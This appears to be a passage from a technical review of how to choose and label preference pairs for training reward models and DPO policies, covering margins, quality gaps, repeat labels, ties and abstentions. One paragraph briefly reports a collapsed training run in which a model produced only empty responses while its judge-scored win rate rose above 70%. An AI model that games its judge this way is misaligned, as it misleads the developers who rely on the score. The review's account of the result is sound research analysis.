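Their examples show that the selection rule avoided pairs whose answers mean the same thing. One prompt was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A single reward model might predict close to 50% for both pairs. The ensemble's predictions diverged only for the second, where the answers differ in meaning.

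### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion. This thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

to each method's results, where w is the win rate against the starting policy, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve has to extend about 5,000 times beyond the data.

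The projection is very sensitive to b, which sets how fast a method improves. A gain that grows from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million implies b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline training. If the ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. Both curves also rest on the assumption that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%, which nobody has tested at that scale.

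### Simulated labels and crowd labels in the same study

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active selection with both kinds of label. They used pairs of short clips of simulated robot movement, not text, and their reward models were small neural networks. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including an ensemble and their own method, PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF tracks uncertainty in 200 directions instead of across all the network's parameters. After each label, it updates its estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard tool for following a quantity through noisy measurements.

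In the main experiment, a formula generated the labels from the true rewards and got roughly 5 to 15% of them wrong. After eight starting labels, each method chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000 pairs by mutual information, the quantity that BALD uses. Zhou and Biyik summarized each learning curve in one number, based on how well the model predicted held-out labels over the whole run:

| Method | Gain from active over random selection |
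|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 |
| Sampling the last layer | 0.03 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 |
| Dropout | −0.02 |

The first three gains are statistically clear, but the last two results are not. The ensemble gained the most from active selection, but PreferenceEKF with active selection still scored 0.05 higher. Active selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so PreferenceEKF with random pairs must have beaten the ensemble with chosen pairs by about 0.04. In this experiment, using a better method to learn from the 60 labels improved the score more than choosing which pairs to label.

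When Zhou and Biyik chose pairs by disagreement or total entropy instead of mutual information, active selection no longer helped the two best methods, PreferenceEKF and sampling the last layer.

Zhou and Biyik then repeated the test with labels from human crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the labels well. They think the likely reason is that the workers had different preferences, which a model of a single annotator cannot represent. They did not test this explanation, for example by training on one worker's labels at a time. The workers may also have guessed on pairs that looked alike, in which case the formula would have overstated the value of close pairs.

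Active selection sometimes works with crowd labels. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on the helpful-harmless data, which many different people labeled too. Zhou and Biyik's test was also much smaller, with 60 chosen labels per run and five runs per task. But their comparison kept the methods, robot tasks and labeling budget the same, so it shows that a gain measured with simulated labels can disappear when people do the labeling.

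## Choosing pairs to label when the policy is trained on them directly

A reward model can learn from two bad answers. If annotators prefer the one with fewer mistakes, the model learns that mistakes matter and can apply this to good answers too. Reinforcement learning then searches for text that the reward model scores highly. DPO skips this search and pushes the policy directly towards one response in each pair and away from the other, so choosing the pairs also means choosing the text the policy trains on.

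Likelihood displacement, in which both responses lose probability, is possible because the DPO loss depends only on the implicit margin. The loss falls whenever the rejected response loses a larger share of its probability than the chosen one. Suppose β is 0.1, and training halves the probability of the chosen response and divides the probability of the rejected response by ten. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, but the policy now writes both responses less often. The lost probability goes to other responses that nobody has compared, so the policy may get worse if both original responses were good.

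A short calculation shows which labels move the policy. Let m be the implicit margin in favor of response A, p the share of annotators who prefer A, and G the direction of training that raises A's log-probability and lowers B's. A label for A moves the policy along G with strength β(1 − σ(m)), and a label for B moves it the other way with strength βσ(m). The average push is

β(p − σ(m)) G.

| Pair | Annotators who prefer A | Policy's implicit prediction for A | Average push, in units of β |
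|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Clear pair, not yet learned | 90% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Clear pair, already learned | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Clear pair, confidently wrong | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |

A developer can compute the implicit margin m before buying a label, but not p. Developers who pick pairs with small margins therefore cannot distinguish the first two rows, and those who pick pairs with large margins cannot distinguish the last two.

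### Small implicit margins

Yang and colleagues tested the implicit margin as a way to choose which pairs to label, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained the model on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, so that its margins were no longer all zero, and then had it write eight responses to each new instruction. They compared choosing the smallest margins, choosing the largest margins and choosing at random, first for picking one of the 28 possible pairs for each instruction and then for picking which instructions' pairs to label. In both cases, choosing the smallest margins produced the best policy and choosing the largest produced the worst.

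More labels did not always help. Training on all 20,000 pairs worked less well than leaving out the 5,000 with the largest margins. But adding the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised the win rate substantially.

The labels came from a fixed scoring model, PairRM, so p is effectively 0 or 1 for every pair, however close the two responses are. When the implicit margin is zero, each label therefore pushes the policy by 0.5β toward the response PairRM scores higher. If people split 55 to 45 on the same pair, the average push would be 0.05β, a tenth as much, and 45 of every 100 labels would push the other way. The experiment shows that small-margin pairs are good ones to label when the labels carry no human noise, but not how much of the advantage would remain with human annotators. Yang and colleagues also assumed that every pair costs the same to label, although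 they acknowledge that some pairs are harder for annotators to judge.

PairRM was also the main judge of the trained policies, comparing their answers with GPT-4's. GPT-4 judged the policies too, to check that they had not merely learned PairRM's quirks.

The implicit margin is a sum over all the words in a response, so long responses can have large margins just because they are long. But dividing by length did not improve the rule. The length-adjusted version won 48% of comparisons against the plain one when both picked the smallest-margin pair for each instruction.

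The advantage of small margins grew over three rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote new responses to 10,000 instructions, and PairRM labeled 5,000 pairs. Policies trained on the pairs with the smallest margins improved every round, while those trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse. A single round that used all the instructions also did worse than three rounds of small-margin pairs.

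Yang and colleagues then varied the number of instructions in each round. Starting with 15,000 and ending with 5,000 gave a win rate of 13.5% according to GPT-4, compared with 12.1% for the reverse order. A better early policy produces better responses to compare in later rounds. But equal rounds reached 13.1%, and PairRM rated them slightly higher, so the evidence for using more instructions in early rounds is weak.

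### Large margins and confident errors

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed nearly the opposite rule. It first selects the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its responses. The policy then generates two responses to each of these prompts, and the rule selects the pairs with the largest implicit margins. It therefore avoids near-ties, or at least pairs that are near-ties by the policy's implicit margin.

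The aim is to find the pairs in the last row of the table, where the policy is confident and wrong. DPO gives these pairs the largest weight, and the policy will probably get many pairs wrong early in training.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two small models with about 800 million parameters each. One continued film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarized Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels in batches of 128 and judged the results. After each batch, the researchers retrained the model from its starting point on all the labels so far. They repeated the whole process with nine random seeds.

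| Task and number of labels | Random | High entropy only | Large margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

The percentages are win rates, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts. Most have a standard error of about one point. On reviews, training with 512 labels on random pairs reached 84%, and training with 256 labels on large-margin pairs did almost as well. Adding the entropy step helped on one task but not reliably on the other, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend choosing pairs by margin alone.

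None of the rules made a difference in the first batch because every implicit margin was still zero. In later batches, the large-margin rule found many confident errors, while random choice produced a fairly even spread of predictions.

The size of DPO's weight does not fully justify the rule, though. If the policy is very confident about a pair and the labels are consistent, the weight is close to 1 when the policy is wrong and close to 0 when it is right, so the average weight on such pairs is roughly the policy's error rate on them. That average exceeds 0.5, the weight of a zero-margin pair, only if the policy is wrong about more than half of them.

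A likelier benefit of avoiding pairs with small margins is that this also avoids near-duplicates, because two nearly identical responses always have a margin near zero.

The same arithmetic helps explain why Yang and colleagues found the reverse. Their policy agreed with PairRM on about 63% of the pairs with the largest margin for each instruction, and on about 55% of those with the smallest. Since the policy was wrong on only about 37% of the large-margin pairs, the average weight of those pairs was probably below 0.5. Yang and colleagues add that Muldrew and colleagues started from a model with no preference training and collected very few labels, whereas their own policy had already learned from thousands of pairs. Large margins also tended to occur where the policy had already moved far from the reference model, and training further on those pairs may have caused overfitting.

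### Choosing by the policy's own gradients

In *ActiveDPO*, Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared the large-margin rule with random selection and with their own method on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The large-margin rule did well on Gemma, but on Llama 2 it started well and later fell behind random selection. They argue that large margins point to errors only while the policy's predictions are poor, because once the predictions improve, the policy already ranks most large-margin pairs correctly. This explains the later rounds better than the first, when all the margins were still zero.

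Their own method, ActiveDPO, ignores the size of the margin. For each pair it computes g, the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards, which describes how training on the pair would change the policy. It then picks the pair with the largest

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g),

where V adds up g gᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. This is the widest-interval rule from reward modeling, with the policy's gradients in place of fixed features. The method updates V after every choice to keep each batch varied.

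A full gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because long responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favor short ones.

In each round, the method selected 50 of 3,000 candidate pairs. ActiveDPO generally produced the highest-reward policies, although the methods ended with similar rewards in one of the Llama 2 tests. A reward model trained on human preferences both labeled the pairs and scored the final policies, so this test again used one consistent set of preferences.

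Lin and colleagues also showed that no single set of pairs is best for every policy. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different halves of a data set, then trained both on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave one copy its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. A data set selected for one policy may therefore work badly for another.

### The quality gap as a training signal

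Other researchers have studied how far apart in quality the two responses should be. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a policy can improve from a pair even if both responses are worse than what it already writes, as long as one is better than the other. The difference between them gives the policy a direction for improvement, which it can follow past the better response.

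Their simplest experiment counts bold section headings. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 of them per response on average. Geng and colleagues trained it on responses with two or three headings each:

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, two responses with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

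Imitation reduced the model's number of headings towards the number in its examples, while DPO increased it far beyond that number. When both responses had three headings, DPO changed almost nothing, as the average push predicts for a tie. The policy that reached 81 headings did so by turning nearly every word into a heading. This is a risk of training on a consistent difference, which moves the policy in one direction without setting a limit on how far it goes.

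The effect also holds for general quality. Geng and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not yet had preference training. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which used much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0.

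The researchers built 21 data sets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models, to see how large the quality gap should be. Performance rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale and then leveled off. The quality of the chosen response mattered mainly when it was well below the policy's own level.

Two of the 21 data sets made the policy worse. Both paired responses from the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters, with responses from another strong model. Training made both the chosen and the rejected responses less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid good behavior. The same kind of pair might be quite useful for training a reward model, because scoring two excellent answers slightly differently does it no harm.

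They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training pushes a student towards the better of two teachers and away from the worse. The difference between the teachers has a component along the correct direction even if both are less accurate than the student. In high dimensions, the teachers' errors usually have little to do with the student's, so the student improves at first. If training goes on too long, it starts to learn the teachers' errors.

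### Selecting for a gap instead of uncertainty

Melikidze and colleagues turned the hypothesis into acquisition rules and tested them against rules that seek uncertainty. For each prompt, they collected one response from each of 30 models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, giving 435 possible pairs. An ensemble of 20 small networks estimated a range of plausible rewards for each response, and each rule used these ranges to select one pair per prompt. A large Qwen model labeled the selected pairs, and the ensemble learned from the labels before the next batch.

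InfoMax picks the pair whose preference probability has the widest range. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues introduce look for a gap:

- Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a random reward for each response from its plausible range and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB takes the pair with the largest possible difference, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's.

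Suppose four responses have plausible rewards of 2.8 to 3.2, 0.2 to 2.2, 0 to 2.0 and −1.2 to −0.8. InfoMax selects the middle two, because the chance that the second beats the third could be from 14% to 90%. DRTS and DeltaUCB both select the first and the last. The ensemble already gives the first at least a 97% chance of beating the last, so a label on that pair would be nearly worthless for training a reward model.

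After about 60,000 prompts, the researchers used each rule's pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, to train a policy by DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The next table shows the gain on a reward-model benchmark and the average gain on four tests of the policy, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. Before training, the reward-model score was 0.290 and the average policy score was 0.506.

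| Rule | What it pairs | Quality gap | Reward model | Policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.51 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two candidates for the best response | 0.27 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | A reliably good response and its toughest rival | 0.18 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
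| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst response | 2.78 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest possible difference | 2.59 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | 3.32 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model, with no judging | 1.63 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

The judge scores responses from 1 to 5, and the quality gap is the difference between the average scores of the chosen and the rejected responses.

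InfoMax produced a good reward model, but the policy trained on its pairs barely improved. Policies trained on pairs from double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB improved just as little, and all three rules selected pairs with a small gap between the two responses. Human disagreement cannot be the reason, since a single language model supplied all the labels. Low response quality may have contributed to InfoMax's result, because it mostly selected responses from small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict. Its chosen responses scored only 3.67 on average, compared with 4.52 for random selection. Low quality does not explain the results of the other two rules, whose chosen responses averaged about 4.86.

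A wider gap was not always better, since MaxMin had the widest gap but did worse than DRTS. The leveling-off point of 0.55 also did not carry over, because random pairs had a gap of 0.96 and still did far worse than the gap-seeking rules. The two studies used different judges and pools, so developers should not treat either number as a general threshold.

The evidence for the gap-seeking rules is much stronger for policies than for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark as noise, so DRTS did not clearly beat InfoMax on it. When they repeated the pipeline with five random seeds, DRTS and DeltaUCB had average gains of 0.277 and 0.282 on that benchmark, about the same as random pairs gained in a single run. But the policies trained on pairs chosen by these two rules had average gains of 0.114 and 0.101, more than twice the gain from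 random pairs.

Much of the policies' gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, which tests general answer quality with a language model as the judge. Without it, the average gain in the main experiment is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax. The methods rank in the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed fewer labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the original UltraFeedback data. Both rules still ranked near the top when the researchers replaced DPO with the related methods IPO and SimPO. Random pairs did much better with those methods than with DPO, but only in large numbers, so part of the harm from small gaps may be specific to DPO.

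### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the result least favorable to active selection. It compares random selection in online DPO with Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which selects first for high entropy and then for large margins. The policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The same judge labeled the training pairs and measured the win rate.

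Active selection gave no consistent gain. Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family. Each average covers only three runs, so many of the differences are within noise. The researchers suggest that a modern model's own responses are informative enough for random pairs to work well.

Each cycle of selection and training took 20.2 times as long with the active rule as with random pairs (181 seconds versus 9). The extra three minutes would be worth spending to save a batch of human labels. They are harder to justify when a language model supplies the labels cheaply, and they are wasted when the rule saves no labels.

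The active rule did prevent some failures. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness against two of the weaker judges, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 and 12 percentage points with random selection but hardly changed with active selection. The drops are averages over runs that differed enormously. In one collapsed run, the model ended up returning only empty responses, while its win rate rose above 70%. A win rate from the judge used in training is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule works.

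This protection was unreliable. In the tests on UltraFeedback, a Llama model trained against the weakest judge lost 9 points on average with active selection and gained 1 with random pairs. With another judge, Gemma and Qwen models lost about 9 points with both active selection and random pairs.

The study is narrow, as the researchers acknowledge. They tested one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. Their result is evidence against choosing pairs with large implicit margins in online DPO, but they did not test choosing pairs with small margins or pairs with a gap in quality.

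### Why the results conflict

The experiments used very different pools. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a response from a model with 671 billion parameters with one from a model a thousand times smaller, so wide gaps in quality were easy to find. In the other experiments on acquisition rules, the current policy wrote both responses. Its best and worst responses to a prompt may be close in quality, which makes it harder for a selection rule to beat random pairs. A developer whose pool comes from a single policy may therefore gain less from a selection rule than one whose pool comes from 30 models.

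The rules also measure different things, since Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins and score gaps correlate only weakly. One study's success with small margins is therefore compatible with another's success with large quality gaps, because a pair can have both. Such a pair is clear, but the policy has not yet learned it (the second row of the first table). Huang and colleagues' measure selects these pairs.

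The stage of training matters especially when choosing pairs with large margins. Labeling these pairs helped small models that had seen a few hundred labels, when confident errors were common, but did little or nothing for stronger models with more training.

None of these comparisons collected human labels for the selected pairs, and such labels could change the ranking of the rules again. Label noise would probably hurt small-margin rules most, because they select some near-ties, and gap-seeking rules least, because people rarely disagree about whether a good answer is better than a terrible one. But there is little reason to pay for a label when the better response is that obvious. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best data set, and on about one pair in five it disagreed with the rule that the larger model's response is better. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score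 of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the rule's free labels.

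## Asking again, allowing ties and recording disagreement

Careful selection is wasted if the pair is then labeled wrongly. With human annotators, a developer can pay for a second opinion, let people mark a tie or decline to answer, or keep every vote instead of only the winning answer. Asking again is pointless when a fixed scoring model supplies the labels, because it returns the same label every time.

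### A second label or a new pair

Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator misses it 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three votes is wrong if all three annotators miss it or exactly two do:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 21.6%.

Three votes per pair remove little more than a quarter of the errors. Asking for the third vote only when the first two disagree gives the same error rate with an average of 2.42 votes per pair. Five votes bring the error rate down to 16.3%.

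Collecting three votes on the same pair and keeping the majority is usually a poor use of the budget for a reward model. Near a tie, the majority vote carries 2.25 times the Fisher information of one label, while single labels on three different pairs together carry 3 times the information of one label if the feature differences are equally large.

Repeat labels reduce errors more when they go to pairs whose first label looks wrong. Suppose a model trained on other pairs predicts the right answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the annotators'. Its prediction differs from the label on 38% of pairs, and 63% of those labels are wrong, compared with 10% of the rest. Replacing the labels on those 38% with new ones lowers the overall error rate from 30% to 17.4% and takes an average of only 1.38 labels per pair. If the model is right just 60% of the time, the error rate falls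 only to 25.8%.

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, turn this choice into a single score, which is a weighted average of up to three kinds of number:

- the model's probability for the current consensus label
- for each label collected so far, the probability it implies that the consensus is right
- 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels, with the weight of an average annotator

An unlabeled example has no votes, so its score uses only the model's highest probability and 1/K. The examples with the lowest scores each get a new label, whether or not they already have one. The weights depend on how often annotators agree with each other and how often the model matches the consensus, so some examples must have several labels from the start.

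The next table applies the rule to preference pairs, with equal weights and annotators who match the consensus 80% of the time.

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| One label, to which the model gives 90% | 0.73 |
| No label, and the model gives one response 90% | 0.70 |
| One label, to which the model gives 10% | 0.53 |
| No label, and the model gives each response 50% | 0.50 |
| Ten votes split evenly, and the model gives each response 50% | 0.50 |

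Labeling a new pair takes priority over relabeling an old one whose label matched the model's prediction. If the old label was surprising, however, relabeling that pair takes priority over labeling a new one that looks predictable.

The last row shows a problem with using the rule for preferences. Goh and Mueller added the 1/K term to favor examples with few votes over ones on which many annotators have already disagreed. This works with ten possible labels. If ten votes and the model were split evenly between two of the labels, the example would score 0.39, while one with no votes and the same model prediction would score 0.30. With only two labels, however, 1/K is 0.5, so an evenly split pair keeps the lowest possible score no matter how many votes it has. A developer would need to cap the number of votes per pair.

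### Results at different error rates

Goh and Mueller tested the value of repeat labels on a data set of robot sensor readings with four classes and simulated annotators. At every error rate they tested, allowing repeats gave at least as accurate a classifier as spending the same budget only on new examples. The advantage grew with the error rate, and they conclude that repeats appear vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. But the version without repeats also used a different rule for choosing new examples, so part of the advantage may come from ActiveLab's rule.

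Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, studied image classification with a single annotator who makes mistakes. They found that active learning can do worse than random selection when labels are noisy, because it picks examples that strongly influence the decision boundary, and wrong labels on those examples do the most harm. Their method uses part of the labeling budget to relabel examples that are close to the boundary or whose labels clash with those of similar examples.

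- At an error rate of 10%, their method was only slightly better than the other ways of choosing repeats.
- At 30%, it reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for random repeats. It corrected 39% of the wrong labels, ActiveLab 28% and random repeats 11%.
- At 50%, its lead was clear.

They also simulated an annotator who confuses particular digits, such as 7 and 1. Accuracy was 70% without repeats, 84% with ActiveLab and 85% with their method.

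These results probably overstate how much repeated labeling helps with preference pairs, because a digit has ten possible labels and a preference pair has only two. If 30% of digit labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other nine digits, two matching labels are right 98% of the time. Two matching preference labels are right only 84% of the time, because two annotators who both err must pick the same wrong response. At an error rate of 50%, the correct digit is still by far the most common answer, but annotators choose each response in a preference pair equally often, so repeated labels can't show which is better.

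Extra votes help even less when people truly disagree. If 55% of people prefer response A to response B, a single label goes to B 45% of the time, and a majority of three votes still favors B 42.5% of the time. Hundreds of votes would show which response is more popular, but 45% of people would still prefer B.

### Letting annotators call a tie

A tie option spares annotators from guessing when they see no difference between two responses. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured how often people use it on Chatbot Arena. Among pairs of models with at least 200 non-tie votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where the winner took at most 60% of the non-tie votes.

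So even when the models were closely matched, people preferred one response in about four out of five comparisons. Some of those choices were probably easy, because two models of similar overall quality can give very different answers to the same prompt. The tie rate may be higher when the responses themselves are close.

Lee leaves ties out of the main analysis because they do not help to show which model is better. For a reward model, a tie is evidence that the reward difference is small, and dropping it can distort the estimate. How much depends on when people call ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two classic extensions of the Bradley–Terry model:

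- In the Rao–Kupper model, people call a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold α. The chance that A wins is σ(d − α), where d is the reward difference.
- In the Davidson model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The ratio of A's wins to B's wins is always exp(d), as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the true reward for response A is 1 higher than for response B, and people call a tie half the time when two responses are equally good. Under the Rao–Kupper model, A wins 48% of comparisons, B wins 11%, and the rest are ties. A reward model trained only on the comparisons with a winner would estimate the difference at 1.47. Under the Davidson model, it would correctly estimate 1. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyzes this kind of bias and proposes a correction, but notes that more preference data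 with human-labeled ties would help progress.

### Training on ties

As Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, annotators for Meta's Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, but Meta merged the top two for training and discarded the rest.

Liu and colleagues instead give each label a number z between 0 and 1, with 1 for "A is better", 0.5 for a tie and 0 for "B is better". The loss becomes

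−z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal. The method assumes that the average label for a pair matches the share of people who prefer A. If 80% prefer A, annotators could meet this condition by choosing A 60% of the time and calling a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The variance of these labels is 0.06, compared with 0.16 without a tie option. Liu and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind leave the expected loss unchanged and reduce the error from limited data. In their experiments, finer scales produced more accurate reward models, and replacing some clear pairs with the same number of ties improved training.

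The assumption can easily fail, for example when an annotator calls a tie to save effort, which pulls the average towards 0.5. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives the label a precise meaning, but annotators then have to predict what others would prefer instead of reporting their own view.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of adding tied pairs to DPO's training data. In the translation experiments, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has no tie label, so it treated the higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. Adding the tied pairs made its policies worse at almost every distance from the reference model.

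Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula in the DPO loss with either of the other two prevented this harm. For a tied pair, the new loss pushes the implicit margin toward zero. Policies trained this way on both clear and tied pairs performed about as well as those trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model.

Training on tied pairs with the Rao–Kupper loss did improve the policy's ability to recognize ties. With β at 0.1, a policy trained only on clear pairs correctly identified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new tied pairs. With the Rao–Kupper loss and tied pairs in the training data, the policy correctly identified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of tied pairs. The policy trained only on clear pairs tended to give one response in a tied pair a large implicit margin over the other, so a large margin from such a policy is poor evidence that people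 would see a difference.

No person labeled these ties. In the summarization experiment, the tie for each prompt was the pair with the smallest implicit margin under a policy trained by DPO.

### What abstentions reveal

A labeler's refusal to answer is also informative if refusals become more common as the choice gets closer. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) studies how to find the threshold at which the better answer changes, as Castro and Nowak did, but allows the labeler to abstain instead of always requiring an answer.

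Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeatedly asks about the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along it. If the labeler answers significantly more often at the first point than in the middle, the threshold must be closer to the middle than to the first point, so the algorithm discards the first quarter of the interval. It does the same at the other end. It also compares the labels themselves and uses whichever evidence becomes clear first.

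For this to find the threshold, abstentions must never become less common as x approaches it from either side, and the labels that the labeler does give must be right at least half the time. To bound the number of questions, let Δ be the distance from the threshold and f(Δ) a function that does not decrease with distance. Yan and colleagues consider two further conditions:

| Condition | Questions needed to locate the threshold within ε |
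|---|---|
| The labeler answers with probability at least f(Δ), and at most ½(1 − CΔ^β) of the answers are wrong | ε^(−2β) / f(ε/2) |
| The labeler answers with probability exactly f(Δ), and f falls by at least a fixed fraction whenever the distance shrinks by a third | 1 / f(ε/2) |

Both bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors. If f(Δ) = Δ and β = 1, locating the threshold within 0.01 takes on the order of a million questions under the first condition and a few hundred under the second. Yan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a much better rate in either case, though for the second condition the proof covers only functions of the form f(Δ) = C′Δ^α with α up to 2.

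The difference arises because labels near the threshold are both rare and nearly random. The labeler answers only a fraction f of the questions, and it takes about ε^(−2β) answers to see which label is more common. But the answer rate changes by a constant fraction between nearby points, which takes only about 1/f questions to detect, so the algorithm could find the threshold from the answer rate alone.

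If the abstention rate is flat around the threshold, abstentions don't help locate it, and the algorithm has to rely on the labels. Lee's tie rates suggest that people hesitate more over close choices, but those rates compare whole models. On individual pairs, people may also decline to choose because the responses are long or the subject is unfamiliar. If such refusals are common far from the threshold, the first requirement fails and the algorithm can discard the wrong part of the interval.

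Yan and colleagues also assume that asking again gives a fresh chance of an answer. This is plausible if each question goes to a new person. But an annotator who doesn't know enough chemistry to compare two answers today will not know enough tomorrow. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, study this case and count every refusal against the budget. Their methods learn which examples the labeler tends to skip while learning the labels. If r is the estimated chance of a refusal and the two labels are equally likely, one of their rules gives an example the score

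1 − r² − ½(1 − r)².

The score is 0.50 for an example that the labeler will certainly answer and 0 for one that the labeler will certainly skip. It peaks at 0.67 when r is one third, because the learner then also learns from the response about when the labeler skips. A developer who wants only preference labels would care less about that information and could give more weight to the chance of an answer.

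### Why annotators split

Vote counts cannot distinguish annotator error from differences in taste. If 30% of annotators overlook a factual mistake in one pair, and 30% prefer the shorter answer in another, both pairs get a 70–30 split, even though the minority is wrong only in the first.

Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out which kind of split was more common. They sorted the causes into ten categories, and a pair could have several. Besides length and errors, the main ones were:

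| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said that it depends on the person's taste, in 53 words. Asking more people to vote would not reveal a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Three of them classified 50 new pairs from each data set and agreed only moderately on the causes, so the individual percentages are rough.

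A majority label erases the difference between a 3–2 vote and a unanimous one. A reward model trained on such labels does not recover that difference, because it scores the two responses in a disputed pair almost as far apart as those in an agreed pair. The public version of HelpSteer2 loses some disagreement even earlier by leaving out pairs on which annotators disagreed strongly, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore those pairs.

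Replacing people with a language-model judge does not recover information about where they disagree. On MultiPref, one such judge declared a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed (76% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%), but in only 43% of the pairs that people considered ties. When people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

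### A vote share or a single standard

Recording the vote share instead of the winner keeps this information. It also makes better use of labels a developer has already bought, because near a tie the majority of three votes retains only three quarters of the Fisher information in the separate votes. The share can serve directly as z in Liu and colleagues' loss.

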